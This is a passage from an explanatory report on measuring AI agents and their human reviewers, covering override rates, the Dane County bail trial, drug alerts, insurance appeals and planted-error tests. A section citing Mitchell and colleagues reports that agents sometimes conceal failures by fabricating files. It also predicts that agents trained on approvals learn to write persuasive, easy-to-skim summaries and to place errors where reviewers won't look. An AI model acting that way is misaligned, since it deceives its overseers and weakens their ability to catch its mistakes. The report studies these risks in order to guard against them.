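Shen and colleagues instead used estimates from three to five experts per patient, who independently judged the chance of recovery if treatment continued. Because these estimates are opinions, the study reports them separately from the known outcomes. Models that ranked patients with known outcomes about equally well could give very different probabilities for patients whose outcomes were unknown. Making the study's own model agree more closely with the experts generally made it less accurate on the known cases, a trade-off that testing only on known outcomes would not have revealed.

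Weighting is a poor substitute for random release in such a hospital. It requires the probability that each patient's outcome became known, which depends on the doctors' own forecast and perhaps on things they noticed but never recorded. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. The paper can establish only a range of possible results if decision makers saw more than the data contain. An exact estimate requires assuming that, among cases with the same recorded facts, the missing outcomes resemble the observed ones.

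Researchers can sometimes use differences between decision makers instead of deliberately releasing people. If cases are assigned to judges at random, researchers can learn something about the people a strict judge would have detained from what happens to those a lenient judge releases. Several studies of bail use this method, including one by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang. The method provides no evidence about people whom every judge would detain.

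### When the warning changes the outcome, or something else does

A correct warning can look like a false alarm if someone acts on it and prevents the harm. Suppose the refund agent also warns employees about customer accounts that criminals may have taken over. Criminals would have stolen from 80 of the 100 accounts it flags, but employees lock enough of them in time to prevent 60 thefts. The log then contains 100 warnings and 20 thefts, so the warnings seem to be right 20% of the time instead of 80%.

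A warning can also bring about the outcome it predicts. If doctors withdraw treatment because a model forecasts no recovery, the patient dies and the forecast appears correct. In both situations, the log has to record how people responded to the warning. An evaluator should treat what would have happened without that response as unknown, just as it is for a refused refund. To estimate it, the shop could take no action on a random sample of low-risk warnings, or have an expert check the flagged accounts for signs of a takeover.

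Outcomes can also change for reasons unrelated to the decisions. If the shop introduces its agent in November and more customers return in December, Christmas may be the cause. Comparing the months before and after can't separate the agent's effect from that of Christmas. The shop should instead assign requests at random to the agent or to employees during the same weeks, so that Christmas affects both groups equally.

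### The Dane County trial

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) used random assignment to compare decisions made by a human alone, a human with an algorithm's advice and the algorithm alone. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to demand cash bail.

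The algorithm is the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on nine factors such as age and criminal history. It rates on a scale of 1 to 6 the risks that a defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime, and flags a high risk of violent crime. A fixed formula turns these ratings into a recommendation for a signature bond or cash bail. The score is much simpler than a modern AI agent. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, its weights seem to come from a standard statistical regression, rounded to whole numbers.

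The judge saw the recommendation in a randomly chosen half of the hearings. The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests and measures how well each decision matched what the person would have done if released on a signature bond. It counts releasing someone who then commits a new crime as a false negative, and demanding cash bail from someone who would not have committed one as a false positive.

Ben-Michael and colleagues rely on these assumptions:

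- Chance alone decides whether the judge sees the score, or chance combined with recorded facts about the case.
- Every case could have fallen into either group.
- Showing the score affects the arrested person's behaviour only through the judge's decision. This would fail if the judge told people their scores and the news changed how they behaved.
- Seeing the score in one case doesn't influence the judge's decision in another. The restriction to first arrests makes this more plausible.

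The random draw guarantees the first two. The method doesn't assume that the data contain everything the judge knew, which is its main advantage over weighting.

### What the trial can estimate exactly

Nobody can count the false positives in either group, because there is no way to observe what people given cash bail would have done without it. The difference in false positives between the groups can still be estimated as a single value rather than a range.

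Random assignment gives both groups the same share of people who would not offend if released, apart from chance variation. Each of these people either gets a signature bond, which is a correct release that the researchers can observe, or cash bail, which is a false positive that they can't. If showing the score raises correct releases by two percentage points, it must lower false positives by two points. Therefore:

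change in error rate = change in false negatives − change in correct releases

where each term is a share of all cases. If a false positive costs *k* times as much as a false negative, the change in correct releases is multiplied by *k*.

A shop can use the same calculation to test whether the agent's advice helps its employees. Suppose employees decide 5,000 refund requests without advice and another 5,000 with it, and the shop inspects the goods only after an approval.

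| | Without advice | With advice | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Approved, honest | 4,300 | 4,400 | +100 |
| Approved, fraudulent | 150 | 130 | −20 |
| Refused, truth unknown | 550 | 470 | −80 |

With advice, employees approved 100 more honest customers, so they must have wrongly refused 100 fewer. They also paid 20 fewer false claims. That is 120 fewer errors, or 2.4% of requests, although the shop doesn't know the total number of errors in either group. Allowing for chance, the true improvement is probably between 0.7 and 4.1 percentage points. The customers must not know whether the employee had advice, because that might change what they claim.

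### What it can only bound

No decision in the trial was based on the score alone, so the trial can only give a range for the score's error rate relative to the judge's. Where the judge and the score agreed, they were both right or both wrong, so these cases don't affect the comparison. Where the judge released someone for whom the score recommended bail, the person's later behaviour shows which was right.

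The uncertainty comes from people on whom the judge imposed bail although the score favoured release. There were 89 such people among the 943 cases in which the judge did not see the score. The judge was right about those who would have offended if released, and the score was right about the rest. Because anywhere from none to all of the 89 might have offended, the 943 cases alone leave a range of about 19 percentage points for the difference between the two error rates. In the other half of the trial, the judge released some similar people, which narrows that range.

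This method can evaluate any algorithm that can produce a decision for the recorded cases, even one that nobody used at the time. The range is narrow when the algorithm rarely recommends releasing people for whom the judge set bail.

### What the trial found

The table shows how often the judge's decisions matched the score. The counts come from an earlier version of the paper, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024).

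| | Score not shown | Score shown |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both chose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Judge chose a signature bond, score cash bail | 195 | 162 |
| Judge chose cash bail, score a signature bond | 89 | 70 |
| Total | 943 | 948 |
| Disagreement | 30.1% | 24.5% |

Seeing the score increased the judge's agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points, but the judge's decisions did not become more accurate. The differences in false negatives, false positives and the overall error rate were all statistically insignificant. Measuring only agreement could therefore have made the score look successful. The judge also did not become better at choosing when to override it.

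Decisions based on the score alone would have been harsher than the judge's. For new crimes, they would have led to substantially more false positives, while the difference in false negatives was generally not significant. The 2024 version also covers missed court dates and violent crime. For violent crime, the score's overall error rate was significantly higher than the judge's.

Which arrangement is better also depends on how much weight each error gets. For new crimes, the data favour the judge over the score once an unnecessary demand for bail counts at least 1.78 times as much as a release followed by a crime. If the two errors count equally, the result is inconclusive. In the 2024 version, the corresponding figure is 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent crime. The low figure for violent crime makes sense because only 5% of cases involved a violent crime, so a harsh rule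 mostly burdens people who would not have been violent. The data did not favour the score alone at any ratio of the two weights from 0.01 to 100.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the score's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model, and asked it to decide each case. Llama 3 would also have demanded unnecessary bail more often than the judge. Far more capable models have since appeared, so this result is better evidence that the method works on new systems than that language models make poor bail decisions.

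Advice usually helps more than it did in Dane County. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), an analysis of many earlier experiments, found that people with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. A company therefore has to test people alone, the agent alone and the two together on its own cases. A refund desk can do this more fully than a court, because it can let the agent decide a random third of requests alone and pay a sample of the requests it refuses.

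The bail results come from interim data covering about 40% of the trial's cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of the method. Their definition of an error also includes bad luck. If a judge releases ten people who each have a 10% risk of offending, one of them will probably offend, and the analysis counts that release as an error. Random assignment spreads this bad luck evenly across the two groups, so comparing their error rates is fairer than looking at either rate alone.

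Another limit is that the definition considers only what people would do without bail. If someone would commit a crime with or without bail, demanding bail counts as correct even though it doesn't prevent the crime. The researchers would have needed stronger assumptions to separate these people from those whom bail would deter.

### Why better decisions may not change the outcome

The final report on the whole trial, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), suggests that this limit matters. It compares outcomes for the two groups over two years. Among people with the second-highest rating for new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the judge could see the score, compared with 58% when the judge could not. Yet across all ratings, 28% of people in the group with the score committed a new crime, compared with 27%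 in the other group, a difference well within chance. Violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly between the groups either.

The Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* mentions that the county changed the timing of first hearings early in the research. This would have made a before-and-after study harder to interpret, because any effect of the change would have been mixed with the effect of the score. Random assignment within the same period separates the two effects.

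Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations for the lack of any effect. The score may have separated high-risk from low-risk people poorly. A review cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found AUROC values of only 0.64 to 0.73 for six such tools, including this one. Bail may also have deterred almost nobody. By the trial's estimate, only about 5% of people would offend without bail but not with it. For the other 95%, no bail decision, however accurate, would have changed whether they offended.

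A refund desk would face the same difficulty if it judged the agent by repeat purchases. If a wrong decision changes whether a customer buys again in only 5% of cases, correcting all 500 of the agent's errors would affect about 25 customers in 10,000, too few to notice amid normal variation in sales. Inspecting the goods from approved requests and from a random sample of refused ones would show the improvement directly.

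## Reading an override rate

Data on goods inspections and repeat purchases takes months to come in, but a refund desk can calculate its override rate every evening, so managers will probably see this number more often than any other. To interpret it, they need to know which actions it counts, how well the reviewer works, and what else can affect it.

### What the count includes

The same log can produce different override rates, depending on which responses count as overrides. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a study of software that prompts doctors to treat high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, found that doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts, or 59.6%. For another 182 alerts, they chose "remind me next visit". Counting these postponements as overrides would raise the rate to 74.3%.

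At the refund desk, the attentive reviewer overrides 590 of 10,000 decisions, a rate of 5.9%. Suppose 40 of the 60 customers whose wrong refusals the reviewer missed later complain and get their money. Those 40 late payments also count as overrides, so the rate rises to 6.3% as complaints come in. Suppose the reviewer also rewords 300 of the agent's replies without changing the decision. Rewording is not an override, but a shop that counted it would report 9.3%.

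Late reversals make recent weeks look better than older ones, because recent customers have had less time to complain. The shop can avoid this by counting only reversals made within a fixed period of the decision, such as 60 days, and leaving out weeks that are not yet that old. It should also report late reversals separately, since they are errors the reviewer missed.

The denominator can change the rate even more. If the reviewer sees only the 1,000 refusals, the 254 overrides give a rate of 25.4%. Dividing them by all 10,000 decisions would give 2.5%, because that total includes 9,000 approvals that nobody could have stopped.

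### One rate and three unknowns

For yes-or-no decisions, the override rate depends on three quantities: the agent's error rate (*e*), the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer overrides (*s*), and the share of right decisions that the reviewer overrides (*f*). Wrong decisions make up a share *e* of the total, so overrides of wrong decisions make up *e·s*. Right decisions make up 1 − *e*, so mistaken overrides make up (1 − *e*)·*f*. Adding the two gives

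override rate = *e·s* + (1 − *e*)·*f*

After review, the wrong decisions are the errors that the reviewer missed and the right decisions that the reviewer overturned:

remaining error rate = *e*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *e*)·*f*

For the refund agent and its attentive reviewer, *e* = 0.05, *s* = 0.80 and *f* = 0.02. The override rate is 0.040 + 0.019 = 5.9%, and the remaining error rate is 0.010 + 0.019 = 2.9%.

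Suppose another shop has an agent that is wrong twice as often (*e* = 0.10) and a tired reviewer who lets almost everything through (*s* = 0.10, *f* = 0.004). In 10,000 decisions, this reviewer overrides 100 of the 1,000 wrong ones and 36 of the 9,000 right ones. The override rate is 1.36%, but 936 of the final decisions, or about 9.4%, are wrong. A manager who took a low override rate as a sign of quality would prefer this shop, even though it has more than three times as many errors as the first.

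Swapping the reviewers separates their effect from that of the agents.

| Agent's error rate | Reviewer | Override rate | Remaining error rate |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 5% | Attentive | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| 5% | Tired | 0.9% | 4.9% |
| 10% | Attentive | 9.8% | 3.8% |
| 10% | Tired | 1.4% | 9.4% |

The worse agent with the attentive reviewer has the highest override rate, but it leaves fewer errors than the better agent with the tired reviewer. When the reviewer is the same, a worse agent has a higher override rate.

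Even an exact override rate can't determine *e*, *s* and *f*, because many combinations produce the same rate. A rate of 5.9% could also come from an agent that is wrong 20% of the time and a reviewer who catches about a quarter of its errors (*s* = 0.255, *f* = 0.01), which leaves 15.7% of decisions wrong. It could also come from an agent that is wrong 1% of the time and a reviewer who catches most of its errors but overrides about 5% of its correct decisions (*s* = 0.80, *f* = 0.0515), in which case review raises the error rate from 1% to 5.3%.

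The override rate limits how much the reviewer can have changed the error rate. Each override changes one decision, so it can add or remove at most one error. With an override rate of 1.36%, the error rate after review must be within 1.36 percentage points of the agent's own. A very low override rate therefore means the final decisions are about as good as the agent's, however good or bad those are.

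Checking whether the overrides were correct helps, but it isn't enough to judge the reviewer or the agent. At the refund desk, 400 of the attentive reviewer's 590 overrides are correct, or 68%. The tired reviewer is right in 100 of 136, or 74%, and so looks better on this measure despite missing 900 errors. The check also can't establish the agent's error rate. An agent that is wrong 5% of the time, with a reviewer who catches 80% of its errors, would produce 400 correct overrides in 10,000 decisions. So would an agent that is wrong 40% of the time, with a reviewer who catches 10%. To tell these cases apart, someone has to examine decisions that the reviewer accepted or test the reviewer on known errors.

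When a decision has more than two possible answers, a reviewer may replace one wrong answer with another. If a share *w* of the overridden errors are still wrong afterwards, the remaining error rate rises by *e·s·w*. For example, if partial refunds were possible and *w* = 0.10, the attentive reviewer would leave 330 wrong decisions instead of 290.

### Why the rate changes when the agent doesn't

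Workload can raise or lower the override rate, depending on which response is easier. At the refund desk, a decision takes effect unless the reviewer acts, so a tired reviewer will tend to override less. A doctor can usually dismiss a drug alert with a click but has to change the order to follow it, so a tired doctor will tend to override more. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research in which doctors paid less attention to each alert as the number of alerts per patient rose. It also describes a medical centre whose new system produced 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system, and a redesign with 75% fewer alerts was better accepted.

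In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) suggest tracking whether reviewers disagree with an agent less over time or as the work becomes more complex. They say such a decline may mean that reviewers are going along with the agent more, rather than that the agent has improved.

The effort of overriding affects the override rate even when the reviewer isn't tired. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) models a person and a robot that pass control back and forth. In this model, an override is worthwhile only if the person's inclination to intervene exceeds a threshold. In the simplest case, the threshold is *h* ÷ (*h* + *a*), where *h* is the burden of switching on the human and *a* the burden on the autonomous system. The threshold is 50% if the burdens are equal and 20% if the human's is a quarter of the system's.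 This is a theoretical result, but by the same reasoning, a shop that requires a written explanation for every override and none for an acceptance should expect fewer overrides, even if its agent makes just as many mistakes.

Blame can have a similar effect. If reviewers have to defend overrides that go wrong but not bad decisions they let stand, accepting is safer for them. Overrides can also increase when reviewers think a decision is someone else's responsibility. In the blood pressure study, some doctors who overrode the alert commented that the matter was for another physician. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers not benefit from the decisions they approve, and that employers remove productivity targets that discourage careful checking.

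A change in the mix of cases can change the override rate even if the agent and the reviewer handle each kind of case as before. The attentive reviewer overrides 25.4% of refusals but only 3.7% of approvals. If refusals rise from 10% to 20% of decisions after Christmas, the overall rate rises from 5.9% to 8.1%.

Override rates for the same alert can differ widely between departments and between patients. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examines an alert that warns doctors when a patient's genes make them process certain anti-inflammatory painkillers slowly. Doctors overrode 4% of the alerts in emergency care, 52% in family and internal medicine, and 57% in rheumatology. They overrode 60% of alerts when the patient had taken such a drug before, and about 4% when the patient hadn't. A hospital's overall override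 rate could therefore rise after it opened a rheumatology clinic, even if the alert and its doctors' habits stayed the same.

An agent's level of autonomy affects when a person can object, which may be why experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it more often.

### Drug-safety alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have studied overrides for decades. When a doctor orders a drug, the prescribing software may warn of an interaction with another drug or a patient allergy. The doctor overrides the alert by keeping the order unchanged. In *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of interaction alerts. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

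A high override rate could mean that the software issues too many pointless warnings or that doctors ignore important ones. O'Sullivan and colleagues found evidence of both, as the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%.

An earlier review, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020), includes Nanji and colleagues' study of outpatient prescribing from 2009 to 2011. Experts judged doctors' overrides against published evidence and guidelines.

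| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Drug allergy | 77.4% | 92% |
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% |
| Patient's age | 79.0% | 39% |
| Drug interaction | 60.2% | 12% |
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% |

Doctors overrode allergy and kidney alerts at almost the same rate. But they inappropriately overrode about six of every 100 allergy alerts, compared with 69 of every 100 kidney alerts. A hospital that looked only at override rates might have switched off both kinds, losing many useful warnings about kidney function.

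The differences between alert types also help to identify the cause. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) argue that similar override rates for every type would point more strongly to fatigue. But Nanji and colleagues found large differences. Interaction alerts had among the most inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate. Ray and colleagues suggest that doctors may have underestimated how relevant these alerts were, or that the alerts were badly designed. If so, showing the severity of an interaction more clearly might help more than issuing fewer warnings.

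Fatigue and false alarms can also reinforce each other. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alarms can lead clinicians to override alerts out of habit and miss important warnings. Appropriate overrides may therefore make later inappropriate ones more likely.

Research on alerts often leaves out the information needed to interpret override rates. Ray and colleagues examined 22 systematic reviews and found that ten reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate. Evidence on harm is also scarce. Poly and colleagues reviewed 23 studies, of which five examined adverse drug events. All five linked inappropriate overrides to an increase in these events.

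### Insurance denials and appeals

Some decisions are reviewed only if somebody complains, as with insurance appeals. Members of Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional public health insurance for older Americans, need their insurer's approval before some kinds of treatment. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million of 52.8 million requests in 2024, or 7.7%. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those they reconsidered.

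These figures give three very different override rates. Insurers reversed 80.7% of appealed denials, about 9.3% of all denials and about 0.7% of all decisions. A critic can't conclude from the highest rate that most denials are wrong, nor can an insurer conclude from the lowest that its decisions are almost always right.

People presumably appeal more often when they have a strong case, so the appealed denials are not a random sample. The share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from about 9%, if every unappealed denial was correct, to about 98%, if the insurer would have reversed all the unappealed denials on appeal. The data can't narrow this range, even if every reversal was justified. Sending a random sample of unappealed denials to the staff who decide appeals would narrow it considerably.

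A reversal doesn't always mean the original decision was wrong. KFF points out that the first request may have lacked the necessary documents. The denial may then have been correct on the information available, although the patient still had to wait for treatment. Approvals are missing from these figures because patients have no reason to appeal them, so an insurer's appeal statistics wouldn't change if it wrongly approved thousands of treatments.

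Differences between insurers are hard to interpret for the same reasons. Members of Kaiser plans appealed 1.6% of denials and won 51.0% of those appeals, while Centene reversed 95.5% of the denials its members appealed. Centene also denied a larger share of requests than most insurers, which could mean it was too strict, but could also reflect different treatments or missing paperwork. KFF notes that the data don't separate types of treatment. They also don't distinguish decisions made with AI from others, so they can help assess appeals as a measure but can't show how good AI decisions are.

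### Disengagement reports in California

From 2014, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report each year how often a safety driver took control because of a technical failure or another concern. *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), an announcement by the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, says that the latest reports cover more than nine million test miles and are not designed for comparing companies. The requirement did not apply to cars operating under deployment permits, so the reports left out much of the driving that matters most to the public.

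Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, treated the disengagement rate as a measure of quality when it criticised Uber's partner Nuro because its cars averaged 646 miles per disengagement in 2025, down from 2,044 in 2024. Comparing one company's results across years avoids some of the problems of comparing rivals, but only if its roads and its instructions to drivers stay similar. The average alone can't show whether the software got worse, because it could also fall if the company moved its tests from quiet suburbs to a city centre or told drivers to take over sooner.

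The count also penalised caution. A company could improve its figure by telling drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make testing more dangerous. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for new regulations explains that companies had to report precautionary and routine takeovers along with the rest. The DMV dropped the measure because it "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The industry had argued against extending the measure and proposed its main replacement, so the change also suited the companies being measured.

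California adopted the new rules on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says that some took effect immediately and others will follow in stages. They replace the disengagement count with several measures:

- **System failures.** A company reports a takeover in testing only if the driver responded to a malfunction or degradation that kept the system from driving reliably.
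- **Immobilisations.** These apply to vehicles operating without a driver.
- **Hard braking in testing.** An event counts if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second, braking at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more.
- **Crashes, police notices of traffic violations, and miles travelled.** The mileage provides a denominator for the other counts.

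Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that a company's reporting duties depend on its permit and on whether the vehicle needs a driver. The second condition makes sense because a car without a driver has no takeovers to count.

The count of system failures reflects safety more closely than the old measure, but it depends on how companies classify events. Suppose a driver takes over because the car is about to turn in front of a cyclist, though all its components are working. One company might report this as a system failure, while another might call it a precaution. Hard braking and crashes are useful checks because sensors or other people can detect them even if the driver never intervenes.

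### When the rate becomes a target

An override rate becomes less informative once people have a reason to change it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Suppose the refund desk's manager wants the override rate below 3%. The reviewer can comply by dropping half of the overrides, whether or not they are correct. That leaves 200 correct overrides and 95 mistaken ones, so the rate falls to just under 3%, but the number of wrong decisions rises from 290 to 395.

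A minimum can do even more damage. If the manager suspects rubber-stamping and demands an override rate of 10%, the reviewer has to overturn another 410 decisions. Only 100 of the 9,410 decisions the reviewer accepted are wrong, so if the reviewer picks the extra overrides at random, they will correct about four errors and create about 406, leaving roughly 690 wrong decisions.

Separate measures for the two kinds of mistake are harder to game. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), which studies ways for users to control what an agent may do, reports both the share of overreaching actions that were blocked and the share of required actions that went ahead, because a system could block more overreach by blocking more of everything. A shop that sets targets for reviewers should likewise use *s* and *f* together, measured on cases with known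 answers.

The same problem arises when a developer trains an agent on reviewers' approvals. Suppose the refund agent's developer is choosing between two versions. The first is wrong on 5% of requests and presents the evidence plainly, so the attentive reviewer approves 94.1% of its decisions. The second is wrong on 7%, but its confident summaries lead the same reviewer to catch only 30% of its errors and overturn only 1% of its correct decisions, so the reviewer approves 97.0%. Training that rewards approval would favour the second version, even though 5.8% of decisions would be wrong after review, compared with 2.9% for the first.

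Mitchell and colleagues describe how this could become a feedback loop. Tired reviewers approve quickly, and training treats their approvals as successes. The agent then learns to produce confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim, which makes careful review even less likely. This can happen whenever approval doesn't reliably indicate correctness, even if the developer doesn't intend it.

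This loop is a prediction; Mitchell and colleagues did not observe it in a deployed agent. It has some support from research they cite, in which people preferred and trusted models that flattered them. They also cite evidence that agents sometimes conceal failures, for example by fabricating files. An agent that could predict what a reviewer won't inspect might learn to put its errors there.

Developers can still learn from overrides if they check them before training. Mitchell and colleagues recommend comparing approvals with independent measures of how well reviewers are working. They also propose tracking whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewers show signs of fatigue. At the refund desk, the developer could train on the answers of experts who never saw the agent's decision, and use the reviewer's overrides only to choose which cases to send them.

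### What the rate is good for

An override rate can serve as an alarm if the level of autonomy, the interface and the reviewers stay the same and the mix of cases stays similar. With 1,000 decisions a week, the refund desk's rate should then be fairly stable, varying by chance between about 4.4% and 7.4% in 95% of weeks. If a faulty update doubled the agent's error rate to 10%, the attentive reviewer's override rate would rise to about 9.8%, and the shop would probably notice within a week.

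The override rate is a less reliable alarm when the reviewer is less attentive. With the tired reviewer, the same fault would raise the rate from 0.9% to 1.4%, which is hard to distinguish from chance in a single week. The alarm can also fail if the agent and the reviewer get worse at the same time. Suppose the agent's error rate doubles to 10% while the attentive reviewer begins to tire, catching half of the errors and overturning 1% of correct decisions. The override rate stays at 5.9%, but the error rate after review rises from 2.9% to 5.9%.

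A shop should watch other signs of reviewers' attention alongside its override rate. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether review times fall while approvals stay constant, and whether reviewers still ask for more information when the stakes rise. Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, after accounting for other causes. They haven't yet tested this, and someone would have to judge which responses were appropriate.

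A high override rate may have a cause outside both the agent and the reviewer. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a hospital alert that reminds staff to verify a patient's home medications. It fired when physicians opened the process before the pharmacists had finished their part. Retraining the physicians to obey the alert would not have fixed the order in which the two groups worked.

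The override rate also helps with planning labour, because correct and mistaken overrides both take time. Suppose the reviewer spends 40 seconds on each decision they accept and six minutes on each one they override. The 9,410 acceptances take about 105 hours and the 590 overrides take 59, so reviewing all 10,000 decisions takes about 164 hours. If the agent's error rate doubled, the reviewer would override 980 decisions and need about 198 hours. The permission-policy study measures this burden directly by counting the prompts and adding up the time people spend on them. It includes the time users need to write their rules in advance, which a count of overrides would miss.

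Overrides are most informative when each one comes with a reason. Shahid and colleagues' draft standard stores the exact change with a rationale and tags, so a company can use the record to improve its policies and workflow as well as the agent. The refund desk could record its reasons using a short list of codes.

| Reason for the override | What the shop should examine |
|---|---|
| The agent misread the evidence | The agent's decisions in similar cases |
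| The reviewer knew something the agent didn't | The information the agent receives |
| The policy is unclear or out of date | The written policy |
| The customer deserved an exception | The rules for granting exceptions |
| More evidence is on its way | Whether the agent should have waited |

The recorded reasons for overrides can be useful even when the override rate is a poor measure. The US Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) used California's disengagement reports to develop an initial classification of what causes automated driving systems to disengage. The state's new *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template* lists nine causes, including software, weather, construction and loss of communication. Companies select one or more for each failure and must describe them in plain language.

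Poorly chosen reason codes produce little information. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, doctors at one hospital explained 33% of their overrides by saying they would monitor the patient, and gave no reason for another 13%. Saying they would monitor the patient describes what the doctors planned to do, but not whether the alert was wrong. The most common reason in the blood pressure study, "will repeat the blood pressure measurement", has the same weakness. A better form would ask separately whether the recommendation was correct and what the person plans to do. It should also ask for a reason in a random sample of acceptances, so that agreeing with the agent isn't always quicker.

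## Testing the people who can override

The override rate depends on both the agent's error rate and two properties of the reviewer, so an organization has to measure the reviewer separately. Asking reviewers how well they check is not enough. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent and felt confident while missing defects that caused no visible failure. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a particular fault. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped people find an agent's errors faster and raised their confidence but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

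### Planting errors in the queue

A planted error is a known wrong decision that the shop slips into the review queue to see whether the reviewer catches it. The share of planted errors that the reviewer overrides is an estimate of reviewer sensitivity (*s*). At the refund desk, a test could run as follows:

1. The shop takes past requests that the agent decided wrongly, according to experts.
2. It copies each request with a new name, date and order number, and marks the copy in a part of the system that reviewers can't see.
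3. It inserts the copies at random times, about one for every 100 real requests.
4. The payment and email systems ignore any marked request, whatever the reviewer decides.
5. The shop records the reviewer's response and then reveals the test.

The fourth step makes the test safe, because no customer gains or loses anything if the reviewer misses the error. It also has to cover side effects, such as a reviewer phoning the invented customer. Reviewers should know that the shop runs such tests, but not when or on which requests.

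If a reviewer catches 80 of 100 planted errors, their sensitivity is probably between 71% and 87%. If they catch 16 of 20, it could plausibly be from 58% to 92%, so an organization can't judge a reviewer on a week's worth of tests.

The planted errors should have the same mix as the agent's real ones, of which 60% are wrong refusals and 40% are wrong approvals. Suppose the reviewer catches 90% of wrong refusals but only 65% of wrong approvals. Overall sensitivity is then 80%, but a company that planted only wrong refusals would report 90%. The past errors should also come from a random sample that experts scored, because errors found through complaints or earlier overrides are probably easier to spot than those nobody noticed.

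The shop should also plant some correct decisions, both to estimate the false override rate (*f*) and to keep reviewers from learning that any case that looks copied is wrong. All planted cases have to stay out of the ordinary statistics, because including 100 planted errors, 80 of them caught, would raise the refund desk's override rate from 5.9% to 6.6%.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving reviewers who miss errors a break, a different task or retraining. They also warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers may reuse the data to evaluate performance. A bonus based on *s* alone would reward reviewers for overriding every doubtful case.

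### Lessons from airport baggage screening

Airports have long planted errors on a large scale. Their X-ray machines project stored images of guns, knives and bombs onto pictures of passengers' bags and record whether the security officer notices. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that officers at one European airport detected 88% of these images. Under EU rules, officers at many airports who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

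The detection rate of 88% may overstate how well officers find real weapons, because some of the test images look fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 officers rate 600 of the images. The officers judged that 34% had a visible flaw, such as a gun that seemed to pass through a shoe, or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a weapon lying where no attacker would hide it. The share was 65% when the machine projected the weapon onto loose items in a tray and 8% when it projected the weapon onto a bag. An officer who learns to spot the flaws will score well without necessarily getting better at finding real weapons. A refund desk has the same problem if its planted requests all lack a courier's tracking number.

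Planting errors can also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. People miss more targets when targets are rare. In the experiments reported in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a letter T among Ls, and only a tenth of the ordinary displays contained one. Extra displays that contained a T, with feedback after each, raised detection in the ordinary displays without increasing false alarms. When students searched for both T and O but the extra displays contained only one of them, detection of the other letter did not improve. Becker and colleagues conclude that the extra displays made targets seem more common and drew attention to items that resembled them.

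Reviewers at a shop that plants only forged receipts might therefore get better at spotting forged receipts but not other errors. If the planting stops, the measured sensitivity may no longer apply. This effect should be largest where real errors are rare. Planting one error per 100 requests would increase the number of errors by about a fifth in a queue where 5% of decisions are wrong, but would triple it in a queue where 0.5% are.

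### The August 2026 study of permission prompts

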